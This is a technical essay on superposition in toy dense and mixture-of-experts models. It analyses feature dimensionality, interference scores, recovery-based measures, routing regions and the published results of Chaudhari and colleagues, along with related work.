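$$\|W_i\|^4 \le \left(W_i^{\top} M W_i\right)\left(W_i^{\top} M^{-1} W_i\right), \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad D_i \le \ell_i .$$

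The leverage scores always add up to $m$, because

$$\sum_i \ell_i = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(W^{\top}M^{-1}W\right) = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(M^{-1}WW^{\top}\right) = \mathrm{tr}(I_m) = m .$$

If the columns span only $r$ dimensions, the same argument with a pseudo-inverse gives a limit of $r$.

The inequality compares two linear readouts of a feature. When features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $D_i$ is the share of a feature's variance explained by the readout along its own column, and $\ell_i$ is the share explained by the best linear readout. Scherlis and colleagues suggested this interpretation of $\ell_i$ without checking it, and the standard regression formula confirms it. If two features are 60 degrees apart, a linear map can recover both exactly, so both leverage scores are 1, but both dimensionalities are 0.8.

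Scherlis and colleagues also showed that the total reaches $m$ exactly when the features split into mutually orthogonal groups and, within each group, the squared projections of the columns sum to the same value along every direction in the group's subspace. Opposite pairs, pentagons and isolated features all meet these conditions.

### What the total says about a mixture of experts

Each expert's total is at most $m$, so the total over all experts is at most $E \times m$. Chaudhari and colleagues report that their dense and mixture-of-experts models both come close to their limits, and conclude that the two pack features equally efficiently.

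A dense model and a mixture of experts can have the same total but different amounts of superposition. A dense model with 20 hidden dimensions could store 40 features in opposite pairs, or two per dimension, for a total of $40 \times 1/2 = 20$. Four experts with five dimensions each could store five features apiece at right angles, or one per dimension, for a total of $20 \times 1 = 20$. The total would also be 20 if all four experts stored the same five features.

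A total near the limit is weak evidence even of efficient packing, because untrained weights often come close to it. If all weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with the same variance, the expected total for one expert is $nm/(n+m-1)$. For the models that Chaudhari and colleagues compare at 100 features, this gives:

| Model | Limit | Expected total with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, $m = 20$ | 20 | 16.8 |
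| 4 experts, $m = 5$ | 20 | 19.2 |
| 10 experts, $m = 2$ | 20 | 19.8 |
| 20 experts, $m = 1$ | 20 | 20 |

The last row holds for any nonzero weights. In one dimension, $D_i$ is the feature's squared weight divided by the sum of all squared weights, so the $D_i$ values within an expert sum to 1.

Ivanov and colleagues provide better evidence that training fills the available dimensions, at least in dense models. They trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features, varying the width from 16 to 512 and the feature sparsity from 0 to 0.99. The totals were close to $m$ throughout, with small shortfalls when features were very sparse. At a width of 512, random weights would reach only about two thirds of the limit, so the result there reflects training.

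Very short columns can also distort the total. If a column is at right angles to all the others, $Q_i = 0$ and $D_i = \|W_i\|^2/\|W_i\|^2 = 1$, whatever its length. An expert with columns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.01)$ therefore reaches the full total of 2, even though it returns only 0.01% of the second feature's value. Scherlis and colleagues set the dimensionality of a zero column to 0 by convention, and note that a nearly zero column has a dimensionality near 0 for almost every direction it could point in. In the example, tilting the short column one degree towards the long one reduces its dimensionality to about 0.25, and tilting it 45 degrees reduces it to 0.0002. Exact right angles are rare in trained weights, but the example shows why a count of non-interfering features also needs a minimum norm.

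### Why features get fractions of a dimension

Because the total is limited, a larger share for one feature can leave less for the others. Scherlis and colleagues analyse how a model should divide its dimensions among features of different importance. Unlike the autoencoder, their toy model must output a single number, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. It computes its output by adding the squares of $m$ weighted sums of the inputs. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

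In this model, feature $i$ adds exactly $2\|W_i\|^2 Q_i$ to the expected loss through interference. Dimensions are best divided so that giving slightly more to any feature with only a fraction of a dimension would reduce the loss by the same amount. Very important features get a full dimension, and unimportant ones get none.

Whether any features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Kurtosis is high for a feature that is usually 0 and occasionally large. If it is 3 or less, every feature gets either a full dimension or none. Features that are active with probability $p$, with values spread evenly over a range centred on 0 when active, have a kurtosis of $1.8/p$, so they can share dimensions only when $p$ is below 0.6.

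At $p = 0.1$ the kurtosis is 18. At that value, if two features with importances 1 and 0.5 compete for one dimension, Scherlis and colleagues' formula gives the first 0.71 of it and the second 0.29. With dense features ($p = 1$), the first would get all of it.

In the ReLU autoencoder, by contrast, Scherlis and colleagues found that a feature's dimensionality stays near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity and importance. This is probably because of the column norms. When a group of features fills its dimensions, their dimensionalities are proportional to their squared norms. The norms must be near 1 for the autoencoder to return each feature at the right strength, so two features sharing a dimension get about half each. A feature's fractional dimensionality therefore depends on the model's task as well as on the feature's importance.

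### The sign of interference

Squaring the overlaps removes their sign, and the sign matters in the autoencoder because its features are never negative. The weights $[1, -1]$ and $[1, 1]$ both store two features in one dimension, and both give each feature an interference score of 1 and a dimensionality of 1/2. But the off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is $-1$ for the first and 1 for the second.

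With no bias and only the first feature active, the ReLU removes the error for $[1, -1]$, as in the earlier example with the input $(0.8, 0)$. For $[1, 1]$, the same input gives $(0.8, 0.8)$. The ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the squared error is 0.64. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active.

The opposite pair makes errors only when both features are active, which is rare. At a feature density of 0.1, two independent features are both active on $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of inputs, and exactly one is active on 18%. The aligned pair makes errors in both cases, for a total of 19% of inputs.

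| Weights | Interference score | Error at $(0.8, 0)$ | Error at $(0.8, 0.6)$ | Expected error at density 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[1, -1]$ | 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.003 |
| $[1, 1]$ | 1 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.067 |

The expected errors assume values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the toy data. They differ by a factor of 20 despite the identical scores. Dropping the second feature would give an error of 0.033, which is much worse than giving the features opposite directions but better than giving them aligned ones.

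Features in larger groups are more likely to interfere with each other. A feature in a pentagon overlaps with four others, and at a density of 0.1, at least one of those four is active on 34% of the inputs that activate the feature. In an opposite pair, the one other feature is active on 10% of such inputs.

Adding up the overlaps without squaring them keeps their sign. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, does this for dense toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, after rescaling every column to length 1. Some of these models were trained partly on inputs altered to increase their error, and the features they kept had sums near $-1$, which Elimadi interprets as a sign of opposite pairs. But any set of unit columns that adds up to zero, such as a triangle or pentagon, gives each feature a sum of exactly $-1$. Positive and negative overlaps can also cancel,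 so a feature with overlaps of 0.5 and $-0.5$ gets the same sum as one with no overlaps. Adding up the squares of positive and negative overlaps separately avoids both problems. Each feature in an opposite pair then scores 0 for positive overlaps and 1 for negative ones, while each feature in a pentagon scores 0.19 and 1.31.

Elimadi also reports higher sums for the features that the models dropped. This result is harder to interpret because the columns for those features had norms below 0.01, and the rescaling made them count as much as the columns for fully stored features.

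Olah and colleagues test interference more directly by setting one entry of $G$ to 0 and measuring how the loss changes. Removing the second feature's effect on the first output lowers the expected error by 0.0017 for the weights $[1, -1]$ and by 0.033 for $[1, 1]$, again a factor of 20. The drawback is that the test needs a separate loss measurement for every pair of features.

### Measures based on recovery

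Shi and colleagues propose two measures that depend on how well a decoder can recover the features. They score each feature by the share of its variance that the decoder explains:

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x_i - \hat x_i)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)},$$

where $\hat x_i$ is the decoder's estimate. The first measure, packing degree, requires a choice of permitted decoders and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It finds the largest set of features for which one permitted decoder achieves $R_i^2 \ge 1 - \varepsilon$ on every feature, and in which each feature overlaps with at least one other. The packing degree is the size of this set divided by $m$.

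The two pairs from the last example show how much the choice of decoder matters. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

| Weights | Permitted decoder | $R^2$ of each feature | Packing degree at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[1, -1]$ | Linear | 0.50 | 0 |
| $[1, -1]$ | Linear, then ReLU | 0.89 | 2 |
| $[1, -1]$ | Any | 0.89 | 2 |
| $[1, 1]$ | Any | 0.50 | 0 |

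A decoder can recover both features of the opposite pair only if it is nonlinear. No decoder can do this for the aligned pair, because a hidden value of 1 could come from either feature.

Whether a pair qualifies also depends on the tolerance and the distribution of the features. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the opposite pair no longer qualifies under any decoder. If active features are instead uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the ReLU decoder reaches an $R^2$ of 0.95 and the pair qualifies again. A reported packing degree is therefore incomplete without the decoder, the tolerance and the feature distribution.

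Packing degree counts only features that overlap with another feature, so an expert that stores $m$ features exactly at right angles has a packing degree of 0. If an expert with $m = 2$ stores an opposite pair on one axis and a third feature alone on the other, only the pair counts. The packing degree is then 1, even though the expert stores three recoverable features in two dimensions. A value above 1 shows superposition, but a value of 1 or less does not rule it out.

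The second measure, superposition benefit, is the reduction in error that overlap makes possible. It equals the lowest error achievable with features at right angles in the same number of dimensions, minus the lowest error achievable with the actual weights, using the best permitted decoder for each. For the opposite pair with binary features, the best right-angle alternative stores one feature and always guesses the average value, 0.1, for the other, which gives an error of 0.09. The actual weights allow an error of about 0.02, so the benefit is about 0.07.

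With linear decoders, the benefit is exactly 0. The opposite pair loses half the variance of each feature, which adds up to the same error as dropping one feature. The same holds for any $n$ uncorrelated features with equal variance, because the best linear readout from $m$ dimensions loses at least as much variance as $n - m$ features contain, and storing $m$ features at right angles achieves that minimum.

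More powerful decoders can recover more features from a hidden state of the same size. Shi and colleagues compare how many dimensions different decoders need when at most $a$ features are active at once. For a single linear map that works for every such combination, the number of dimensions grows almost as fast as $a^2$. A decoder that searches for a sparse set of features consistent with the hidden state can succeed with a number roughly proportional to $a$, if the weights are suitable. An expert in the toy model performs no such search, so its output might be poor even if a high packing degree with that decoder shows that the hidden state contains enough information to recover the features.

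Both measures apply to one set of weights at a time, so in a mixture they describe a single expert on the inputs the router sends it. Routing can therefore change the result even when the weights stay the same. Suppose the expert with $W = [1, -1]$ receives only inputs on which at least one of its two binary features is active. Both are then active on 5.3% of its inputs instead of 1%. With no bias, the $R^2$ of the expert's own ReLU decoder falls from 0.89 to 0.79, and its packing degree at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ falls from 2 to 0. An unrestricted decoder now recovers both features perfectly, because the hidden value is 0 only when both are active.

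## Which experts store which features

Norms and interference scores describe one expert at a time, so they cannot show whether several experts store the same feature. Chaudhari and colleagues compare experts by eye, using one norm chart per expert, and do not measure feature sharing with a single number. When the features are known, standard statistics can provide that number.

### The feature-by-expert table

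The starting point is a table of squared feature norms, with one row per feature and one column per expert:

$$A_{ie} = \|W^e_i\|^2 .$$

Suppose three experts store four features to different degrees.

| Feature | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Experts with norm above 0.5 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 2 | 1.73 |
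| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 3 |

The count of experts uses the same cut-off of one half as Liu and colleagues, which is a squared norm of 0.25. The participation ratio of feature $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{\left(\sum_e A_{ie}\right)^2}{\sum_e A_{ie}^2}.$$

This is the measure from Guo and colleagues, summed over experts instead of features, so it gives the effective number of experts that store one feature. Feature 3 has a value of 1.73 because expert 2 stores it only partly and expert 3 hardly stores it at all.

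Feature 4 has the same ratio as feature 2, although every expert returns only 4% of its value. Untrained weights cause the same problem. With ten experts of ten dimensions each and random Gaussian weights, the ratio is about 8.5 for a typical feature. The participation ratio is therefore informative only for features whose norm exceeds a minimum in at least one expert.

Six entries in the table pass the cutoff of one half, but they belong to only three features, so a stored feature has two copies on average.

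Whether a feature looks shared can depend on the cut-off. Feature 3 has norms of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, so it belongs to one expert at a cut-off of 0.7, to two at 0.5 and to all three at 0.1. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports a similar effect in six trained models. At a selection rate of 1%, between 46% and 64% of the selected neurons counted as exclusive, depending on the model, compared with 19% to 25% at 12.5%.

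The same paper measures how unevenly neurons are spread over experts using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the experts' squared shares and the inverse of the participation ratio. Small sets of neurons look concentrated by chance, since a single neuron always lies in a single expert, so the paper compares the exclusive neurons with random subsets of the same size. The exclusive neurons are 1.08 to 1.66 times as concentrated on average.

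These statistics leave out the router, but a copy of a feature is useful only if its expert runs when the feature is active. Let $q_{ie}$ be the share of inputs containing feature $i$ on which expert $e$ runs. For $k = 1$, summing $q_{ie}$ over the experts that store feature $i$ gives its coverage, the share of inputs containing the feature that reach one of those experts. If only expert 1 stores feature 1, and the router sends it 30% of the inputs containing that feature, the coverage is 0.3 even if expert 1 stores the feature perfectly.

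### Comparing hidden spaces

In the toy model, comparing the directions in which two experts store a feature is meaningless. Each expert has its own hidden space, and rotating that space leaves the expert's output unchanged, as in the dense model. Routing is also unchanged, because it depends on the input and not on the hidden state.

For example, two experts with equal biases might each store features 1 and 2 at right angles:

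$$W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second matrix is the first rotated by 90 degrees, and the two experts return the same output for every input. But feature 1's column is $(1, 0)$ in expert 1 and $(0, 1)$ in expert 2, so the dot product of the two columns is 0. Rotating by a different angle can give any value between $-1$ and 1.

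The Gram matrix $G^e = (W^e)^{\top}W^e$ does not change under rotation, and here it is the identity matrix for both experts. Its rows and columns stand for features, so it can even be compared between experts of different widths. One way to do this is to treat the two matrices as long lists of numbers and compute their cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{i,j} G^1_{ij}\,G^2_{ij}}{\|G^1\|_F\,\|G^2\|_F}.$$

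The similarity is 1 for the two experts above and 0 for experts that have no feature in common. If expert 2 stored features 1 and 2 as an opposite pair instead, the similarity would be 0.71, even though both experts would still store the same features. Comparing only the diagonals, which hold the squared norms, would still give 1. The diagonals show which features two experts share, and the full matrices also show whether the experts arrange those features the same way.

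### When routing prevents interference

Chaudhari and colleagues use an idealised construction for $k = 1$ to explain why a mixture might need less superposition. The idea is that features cannot interfere if the router sends them to different experts. The construction assumes that no input has more than $a$ active features and that each expert has at least $a$ hidden dimensions. Every possible set of $a$ features gets its own expert, which stores those features at right angles, and the router sends each input to an expert whose set contains all its active features.

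The toy model's linear router can do this. If each expert's score is the sum of the values in its set, the router picks the expert with the $a$ largest values. When fewer than $a$ features are active, several experts tie, but any of them works. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that such a mixture can match any dense model on these inputs. In fact, it reconstructs every input perfectly, which a dense model with superposition often fails to do.

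The difficulty is that the construction needs 15,504 experts for 20 features with at most five active. It removes superposition by storing a copy of each feature in 3,876 of those experts.

With few experts, whether features in different experts interfere depends on the details of the model. Suppose a mixture has four features and two experts with $m = 2$. Expert 1 stores features 1 and 2 at right angles, expert 2 does the same for features 3 and 4, and all biases are 0. Each expert's router score is the sum of its two features.

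With $k = 1$, the router sends the input $(0.8, 0, 0.4, 0)$ to expert 1, which returns $(0.8, 0, 0, 0)$. Feature 3 has no effect on the value returned for feature 1, so the claim holds. But the model loses feature 3, which gives a squared error of 0.16. A dense model with $m = 2$ that stored features 1 and 3 as an opposite pair would return $(0.4, 0, 0, 0)$, with a squared error of 0.32.

But the mixture has four hidden dimensions in total, and a dense model with four would store every feature at right angles and make no error. Dense models can also keep groups of features apart without a router. Elhage and colleagues found that features in dense models often form small groups in perpendicular subspaces, so the groups do not interfere with each other. In this example, the advantage of routing is that it uses only two dimensions for any one input.

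With $k = 2$, both experts run and the claim fails. If only feature 1 is active, at 0.8, expert 1 gets a gating weight of 0.69 and the output for feature 1 is 0.55. Adding feature 3 at 0.4 lowers the weight to 0.60 and the output for feature 1 to 0.48, even though both features have an interference score of 0 in every expert. The model could avoid this interference through the router by making all router scores very small, which keeps both gating weights near one half, and giving every column a squared length of 2 to compensate.

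The claim can also fail with $k = 1$ if two experts store the same feature. Suppose expert 2 also stores feature 1, in the direction opposite to feature 3. When only one feature is active, the router still sends feature 1 to expert 1 and feature 3 to expert 2. But the input $(0.4, 0, 0.8, 0)$ goes to expert 2, where the two features partly cancel. The output is $(0, 0, 0.4, 0)$, with an error of 0.32. Without the extra copy, the output would be $(0, 0, 0.8, 0)$, with an error of 0.16.

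Training may still favour the copy because it helps on other inputs. For $(0.4, 0, 0, 0.8)$, expert 2 returns both features exactly, whereas without the copy it would lose feature 1. Whether the copy helps overall depends on how often feature 1 appears with feature 3 and how often with feature 4.

An interference score for a whole mixture should therefore count an overlap only when the expert concerned runs on inputs that contain both features:

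$$Q_i^{\text{routed}} = \sum_{j \neq i}\sum_{e} P(e \text{ runs} \mid i, j \text{ active})\left(\hat W^e_i \cdot W^e_j\right)^2 .$$

In the last example, if the router picks each expert for half of the inputs that contain features 1 and 3, the overlap between these two features adds 0.5 to each feature's score. The score still doesn't count interference that acts through the gating weights.

### Top-1 routing and convex cones

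For $k = 1$, the router divides the space of inputs into simple regions. If $v_e$ is the row of the router matrix that gives expert $e$'s score, this expert runs when

$$(v_e - v_j)\cdot x > 0 \quad \text{for every other expert } j.$$

Multiplying $x$ by a positive number does not change the sign of any of these products. If two inputs meet all the conditions, so does every weighted average of them. The region is therefore a convex cone, a wedge with its tip at the origin.

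With two features, three experts might have the router rows $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.7, 0.7)$. The input $(0.8, 0.6)$ then gives scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.98, so expert 3 runs. It runs whenever the larger feature value is less than about 2.3 times the smaller. Otherwise, expert 1 runs if feature 1 is larger, and expert 2 runs if feature 2 is larger.

Chaudhari and colleagues trained three models of this size, with $m = 1$, that differed only in their initialisation. The first sent every input to one expert and had a loss of 0.08. The second sent the small share of inputs with feature 1 active to another expert and had a loss of 0.04. The third had the lowest loss, 0.025, and used one expert for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone, and one for both. Three models are too few to establish a general link between even routing and low loss, but the ordering makes sense because one hidden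 dimension is enough for a single active feature, and in the third model only the expert for both features has to compress two.

Chaudhari and colleagues say an expert "occupies" a feature if the router sends it inputs that contain only that feature. The strength of the feature doesn't matter, because the regions are cones. The occupying expert has the highest entry in the feature's column of the router matrix, so you can identify it without running the model. Because the regions are convex, an expert that occupies features 1 and 2 also receives every input that contains only those two.

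*Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (Su, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a router has a bias term, its top-1 regions are still convex but need not be cones. For example, if expert 1's score is the value of feature 1 and expert 2's score is always 0.3, the router sends feature 1 to expert 2 when its value is below 0.3 and to expert 1 when its value is above 0.3.

Su and colleagues show that when the router selects $k > 1$ experts, each combination of selected experts has a convex region, but a single expert's region need not be convex because it joins the regions of several combinations. With three experts and $k = 2$, expert 1 runs whenever the router selects experts 1 and 2 or experts 1 and 3. If the three experts' scores are $0.4(x_1 + x_2)$, $x_1$ and $x_2$, expert 1 runs at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ but not at their midpoint, $(0.5, 0.5)$, so its region is not convex.

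| Input | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Selected experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 and 3 |

Expert 1 runs on either feature alone but not on their average. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore warn that the idea of occupying features may not carry over to $k > 1$. Part of the idea still holds if the router has no bias, because scaling an input then never changes the ranking of the scores, so a lone feature always goes to the same $k$ experts. But when several features are active, the experts chosen for each feature alone no longer determine which experts run.

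### Setting the router's starting weights

Chaudhari and colleagues call an expert specialised if it occupies certain features and stores them with relatively little interference. They propose this definition as an alternative to judging specialisation by how evenly the router spreads inputs over the experts. The two conditions are separate, because an expert can occupy a feature without storing it, or store a feature that the router sends elsewhere.

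To see whether the conditions occur together, they trained models with $n = 20$, $m = 5$, $E = 4$ and $k = 1$, and assigned features to experts through the router's initial weights.

| Initial assignment | Feature importance | Non-interfering features after training |
|---|---|---|
| One feature per expert ("diagonal") | Falls from feature 1 to 20 | Each expert stores its assigned feature and no other |
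| Five consecutive features per expert ("ordered k-hot") | Falls from feature 1 to 20 | Expert 1 stores four of its five; the others store none of theirs and none of the top five |
| Five random features per expert, no overlap ("random k-hot") | Random order | Each expert stores only the most important feature or features in its set |

An expert's isolated features were the important ones from its initial set. When all features were equally important, every feature was in superposition, but the interference scores of an expert's assigned features were still on average 1.03 standard deviations below that expert's mean.

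The published formulas imply that these $k = 1$ routers stayed as initialised unless the training loss had an additional term. If the routers did stay fixed, the experiments show that routing affects what experts store, but they cannot show that storing a feature causes an expert to receive more inputs containing it.

The stated feature sparsity also matters. Chaudhari and colleagues give it as $S = 0.1$, which by their definition means that each feature is active on 90% of inputs, so on average 18 of the 20 features are active at a time. If this value is correct, the setting is close to the fully dense one, in which the dense model with the same $n$ and $m$ also had no superposition. Most of the experts had fewer isolated features than that model, with one or none compared with its five.

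When dense features are equally important, a model can store arbitrary mixtures of them. If it keeps an arbitrary five-dimensional projection of the 20 features, the columns have an average squared length of 0.25 and an average interference score of about 0.75. High interference scores are therefore possible even when features are dense, so the result for equal importance doesn't settle whether the features were that dense.

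### How often experts receive the features they store

Chaudhari and colleagues also trained 200 larger models with $n = 100$, $m = 10$ and $E = 10$, half with Xavier initialisation and half with k-hot initialisation, which gives 1,000 experts for each initialisation. They sorted the experts by their number of non-interfering features and measured how often each expert ran when those features were active.

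| Non-interfering features | Experts, Xavier | Runs when active with others | Runs when active alone | Experts, k-hot | Runs when active with others | Runs when active alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | – | – | 335 | – | – |
| 1 | 387 | 17.94% | 67.18% | 382 | 23.94% | 100% |
| 2 | 138 | 30.29% | 95.65% | 227 | 46.61% | 100% |
| 3 | 13 | 40.19% | 100% | 47 | 62.00% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 14.69% | 100% | 8 | 70.30% | 100% |
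| 5 | 0 | – | – | 1 | 74.79% | 100% |

46% of the Xavier experts and 34% of the k-hot experts have no non-interfering features. Xavier experts average 0.71 such features and k-hot experts average 1.01, although each expert has ten dimensions. These counts depend on the cut-offs for the norm and the interference score, which Chaudhari and colleagues don't state.

A router without a bias always sends a lone feature to the same expert, so each feature's "alone" figure must be either 0% or 100%. The average of 67.18% therefore means 260 of the 387 experts always receive their isolated feature when it is alone, and the other 127 never do. If routing and storage were unrelated, only about 39 would receive it. This is good evidence that experts tend to isolate the features the router sends them.

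The table does not report feature sparsity, but we can estimate it from the k-hot figures. Suppose each expert starts with ten features and training leaves the router unchanged, so that an expert's score is the sum of its ten features. At a feature density of 0.1, an expert would run on about 24% of inputs that contain a particular one of its features and about 46% of inputs that contain a particular two, close to the reported 23.94% and 46.61%. The match is looser for three features, with 67% predicted and 62% reported. At a density of 0.9, which corresponds to $S = 0.1$, the predictions for one and two features would both be only about 11%.

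These models therefore probably had a density of 0.1, and their routers probably stayed as initialised. The "$S = 0.1$" in the smaller experiments may also be a mistake for a density of 0.1. If so, a dense model would have superposition, and the isolated features in those experiments would be more informative than the stated setting suggests.

If the density was 0.1, an active feature is the only one active about three times in 100,000. The "alone" columns therefore describe a situation that almost never arises in the data.

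The router selects a Xavier-initialized expert with one isolated feature 17.94% of the time that the feature is active, almost twice the expert's overall usage of 9.6%. The other nine experts receive the remaining 82.06%, or about 9.1% each. If none of them stores the feature, its coverage is 0.18 and the model loses it on more than four fifths of its appearances. If all of them store it, its coverage is 1 and the feature has ten copies, most of them presumably in superposition. The published figures do not distinguish these cases, but a feature-by-expert table of squared norms would.

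K-hot initialisation raises the expert's share to 23.94%, leaving 76% for the others. At a density of 0.1, an average input has ten active features. If the 23.94% holds for every feature, 2.4 of the ten belong to the selected expert's set, and the other 7.6 belong to experts that do not run.

This may explain why so few features are isolated. The ten experts have ten hidden dimensions each, 100 in total for 100 features, so each expert could store only its own ten features, at right angles to one another. Such a model would lose about three quarters of the active features on every input. Experts can reduce that loss by storing features from other experts' sets, but with only ten dimensions, each must then use superposition or drop some of its own features.

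### Specialisation in trained models

Chaudhari and colleagues describe their experts as organised around "coherent feature combinations". All features in the toy data are independent, so no five belong together more than any other five. "Coherent" can therefore only mean that the expert occupies and isolates the features in its combination. Features in text have related meanings, so text allows a stricter test of coherence.

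*RouterInterp* applies such a test to two language models, OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b. The method takes candidate features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a hidden state into many rarely active parts. For each expert, it finds the 20 features that best predict when the router selects that expert, then sorts the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features would all fall into one cluster if it covered a single topic, and into about 16.6 clusters if the features were random. The averages were 10.8 clusters for OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, each measured in one layer, so an expert's features are somewhat related but cover many subjects.

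*RouterInterp* suggests that unrelated features suit the same expert because they are rarely active together and so rarely interfere. This fits the toy model, where an overlap causes errors mainly on inputs that contain both features. However, the clusters can't show whether experts share features, because the method assigns each feature to at most one expert.

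## Dense and mixture-of-experts toy models across sparsity levels

Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether sparse experts reduce superposition by training one dense model and three mixture-of-experts models on data with 100 equally important features. Each model had 20 hidden dimensions in total. The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and the mixture-of-experts models stored fewer as the number of experts increased.

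| Model | Width $m$ | Experts run, $k$ | Active fraction | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | 1 | Highest |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | Second |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | Third |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 0.25 | Lowest |

Chaudhari and colleagues also conclude that the mixtures represent as many features as the dense model, with less overlap. This is hard to reconcile with the curves, because every model has 20 hidden dimensions, so fewer features per dimension means fewer features overall, at least when the router uses all experts about equally. If the dense model stored 2 features per dimension and a mixture stored 1.5, the totals would be 40 and 30, and the mixture would have fewer than 30 distinct features if its experts shared any. Part of the reduction in superposition may therefore come from dropping features.

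### The size of the loss gap

Averaged over five runs, the dense model reconstructed its inputs better at every sparsity level. Chaudhari and colleagues report a gap of about 0.03 to 0.08 that narrows as the number of experts grows, and they call it negligible. In their abstract, they suggest that sparse networks may be easier to interpret "without sacrificing performance", which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

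How much worse the mixtures perform depends on the units of the gap, which is probably not a difference in mean squared error per feature. At density $p$, a model that always returns each feature's average value has an error of $p/3 - p^2/4$ per feature, which is 0.083 at $p = 1$ and 0.031 at $p = 0.1$. In those units, a gap of 0.03 at $p = 0.1$ would mean that the mixture did no better than always returning the average, while the dense model was almost perfect.

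The published plot shows the logarithm of the loss, and the gap is consistent with base-10 logarithms. When every feature is active, the dense model's 20 dimensions can capture about 20% of the variance of 100 features, and the five dimensions that a mixture uses on each input can capture about 5%. The ratio of the mixture's remaining error to the dense model's is therefore about 95 to 80, which has a base-10 logarithm of 0.075. If this reading is right, the mixtures' error is about 7% to 20% higher than the dense model's, a modest increase given that they use a quarter of the hidden dimensions on each input.

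Loss is comparable only between models at the same density. Elhage and colleagues point out that changing the sparsity changes the task, so a lower loss on sparser data does not mean the model is better.

Superposition can explain part of the dense model's advantage. At a density of 0.1, dropping a feature adds about 0.033 to the error if the model returns 0 for it. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, a model that stores 20 features at right angles drops the other 80, for a total error of 2.67. If it instead stores 40 features in 20 opposite pairs, it drops only 60, which adds 2.00, and interference within the pairs adds 0.07, so the total error is 2.07, or 22% lower.

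Superposition helps more as features get rarer, because the loss from dropping a feature is proportional to $p$ and the interference within a pair is proportional to $p^2$. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) likewise derives a loss proportional to the density for autoencoders without superposition, though its activation functions are odd powers instead of the ReLU.

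### Separating width from routing

In their abstract, Chaudhari and colleagues link lower superposition to a smaller active fraction. But the mixtures with 4 and 20 experts both have an active fraction of 0.25, so the active fraction cannot explain the difference between them. The dense model differs from the mixtures in both active fraction and sub-network width.

Width matters because narrow spaces have less room for overlapping features. If all columns have length 1 and no two have a dot product above 0.5, they must be at least 60 degrees apart. One dimension then has room for 2 columns, two dimensions for 6, five for at least 40, and 20 for more than 17,000. That is 2, 3, at least 8, and more than 850 columns per dimension. The order is the same as in the results, although this calculation doesn't involve routing.

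In the dense models of Elhage and colleagues, the number of stored features grew in proportion to width, but this pattern cannot extend to a width of 1 when features are very sparse. A one-dimensional expert can represent two features in opposite directions, but a third must point the same way as one of them, and the ReLU cannot remove the resulting interference. In wider models, features can have small positive overlaps that a negative bias can filter out.

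However, pairs of features in opposite directions fit equally well at any width and store 2 features per dimension. If width were the only cause, the curves should stay close together at moderate sparsity and separate only when the dense model stores more than about 2 features per dimension. A clear gap below that point would suggest that something else also reduces superposition.

Routing could be that other cause, because it changes how often each feature is active in an expert's inputs. In the k-hot experiments with ten experts, suppose features have a density of 0.1 and the router treats all ten of an expert's initial features alike. Each of those ten is then active on about 24% of the expert's inputs, while each of the other 90 is active on about 8%. Isolating its initial features therefore helps the expert more, because two of them are more often active together, and storing the others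 helps it less.

A dense model with $m = 5$, trained on all the inputs, would show how much of the reduction in the four-expert mixture comes from width alone. Dense models with $m = 2$ and $m = 1$ would do the same for the other mixtures, although averaging the outputs of several experts complicates those comparisons.

Random routing would test the effect of the router. If each input goes to one of the four experts at random, every expert trains on the same distribution of data, and each should end up like a separate dense model with $m = 5$. Any further drop in features per dimension under the actual router would come from how it assigns inputs to experts.

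The four-expert mixture may already have a fixed router, because it has $k = 1$ and no load-balancing loss, and a single selected expert always has a weight of 1, as *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) also notes. The routers of the other two mixtures could learn, so the three mixtures may differ in whether their routers learned as well as in width, $k$ and the number of experts. A fixed router still sends similar inputs to the same expert, so it is not equivalent to a random draw.

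Isolating the effect of the active fraction requires changing $k$ while keeping the experts the same. For example, 20 experts of width 1 could run with $k = 1$, 2, 5, 10 and 20. At $k = 20$ every expert runs on every input, so the model uses 20 hidden dimensions, like the dense model, but still divides them into separate experts.

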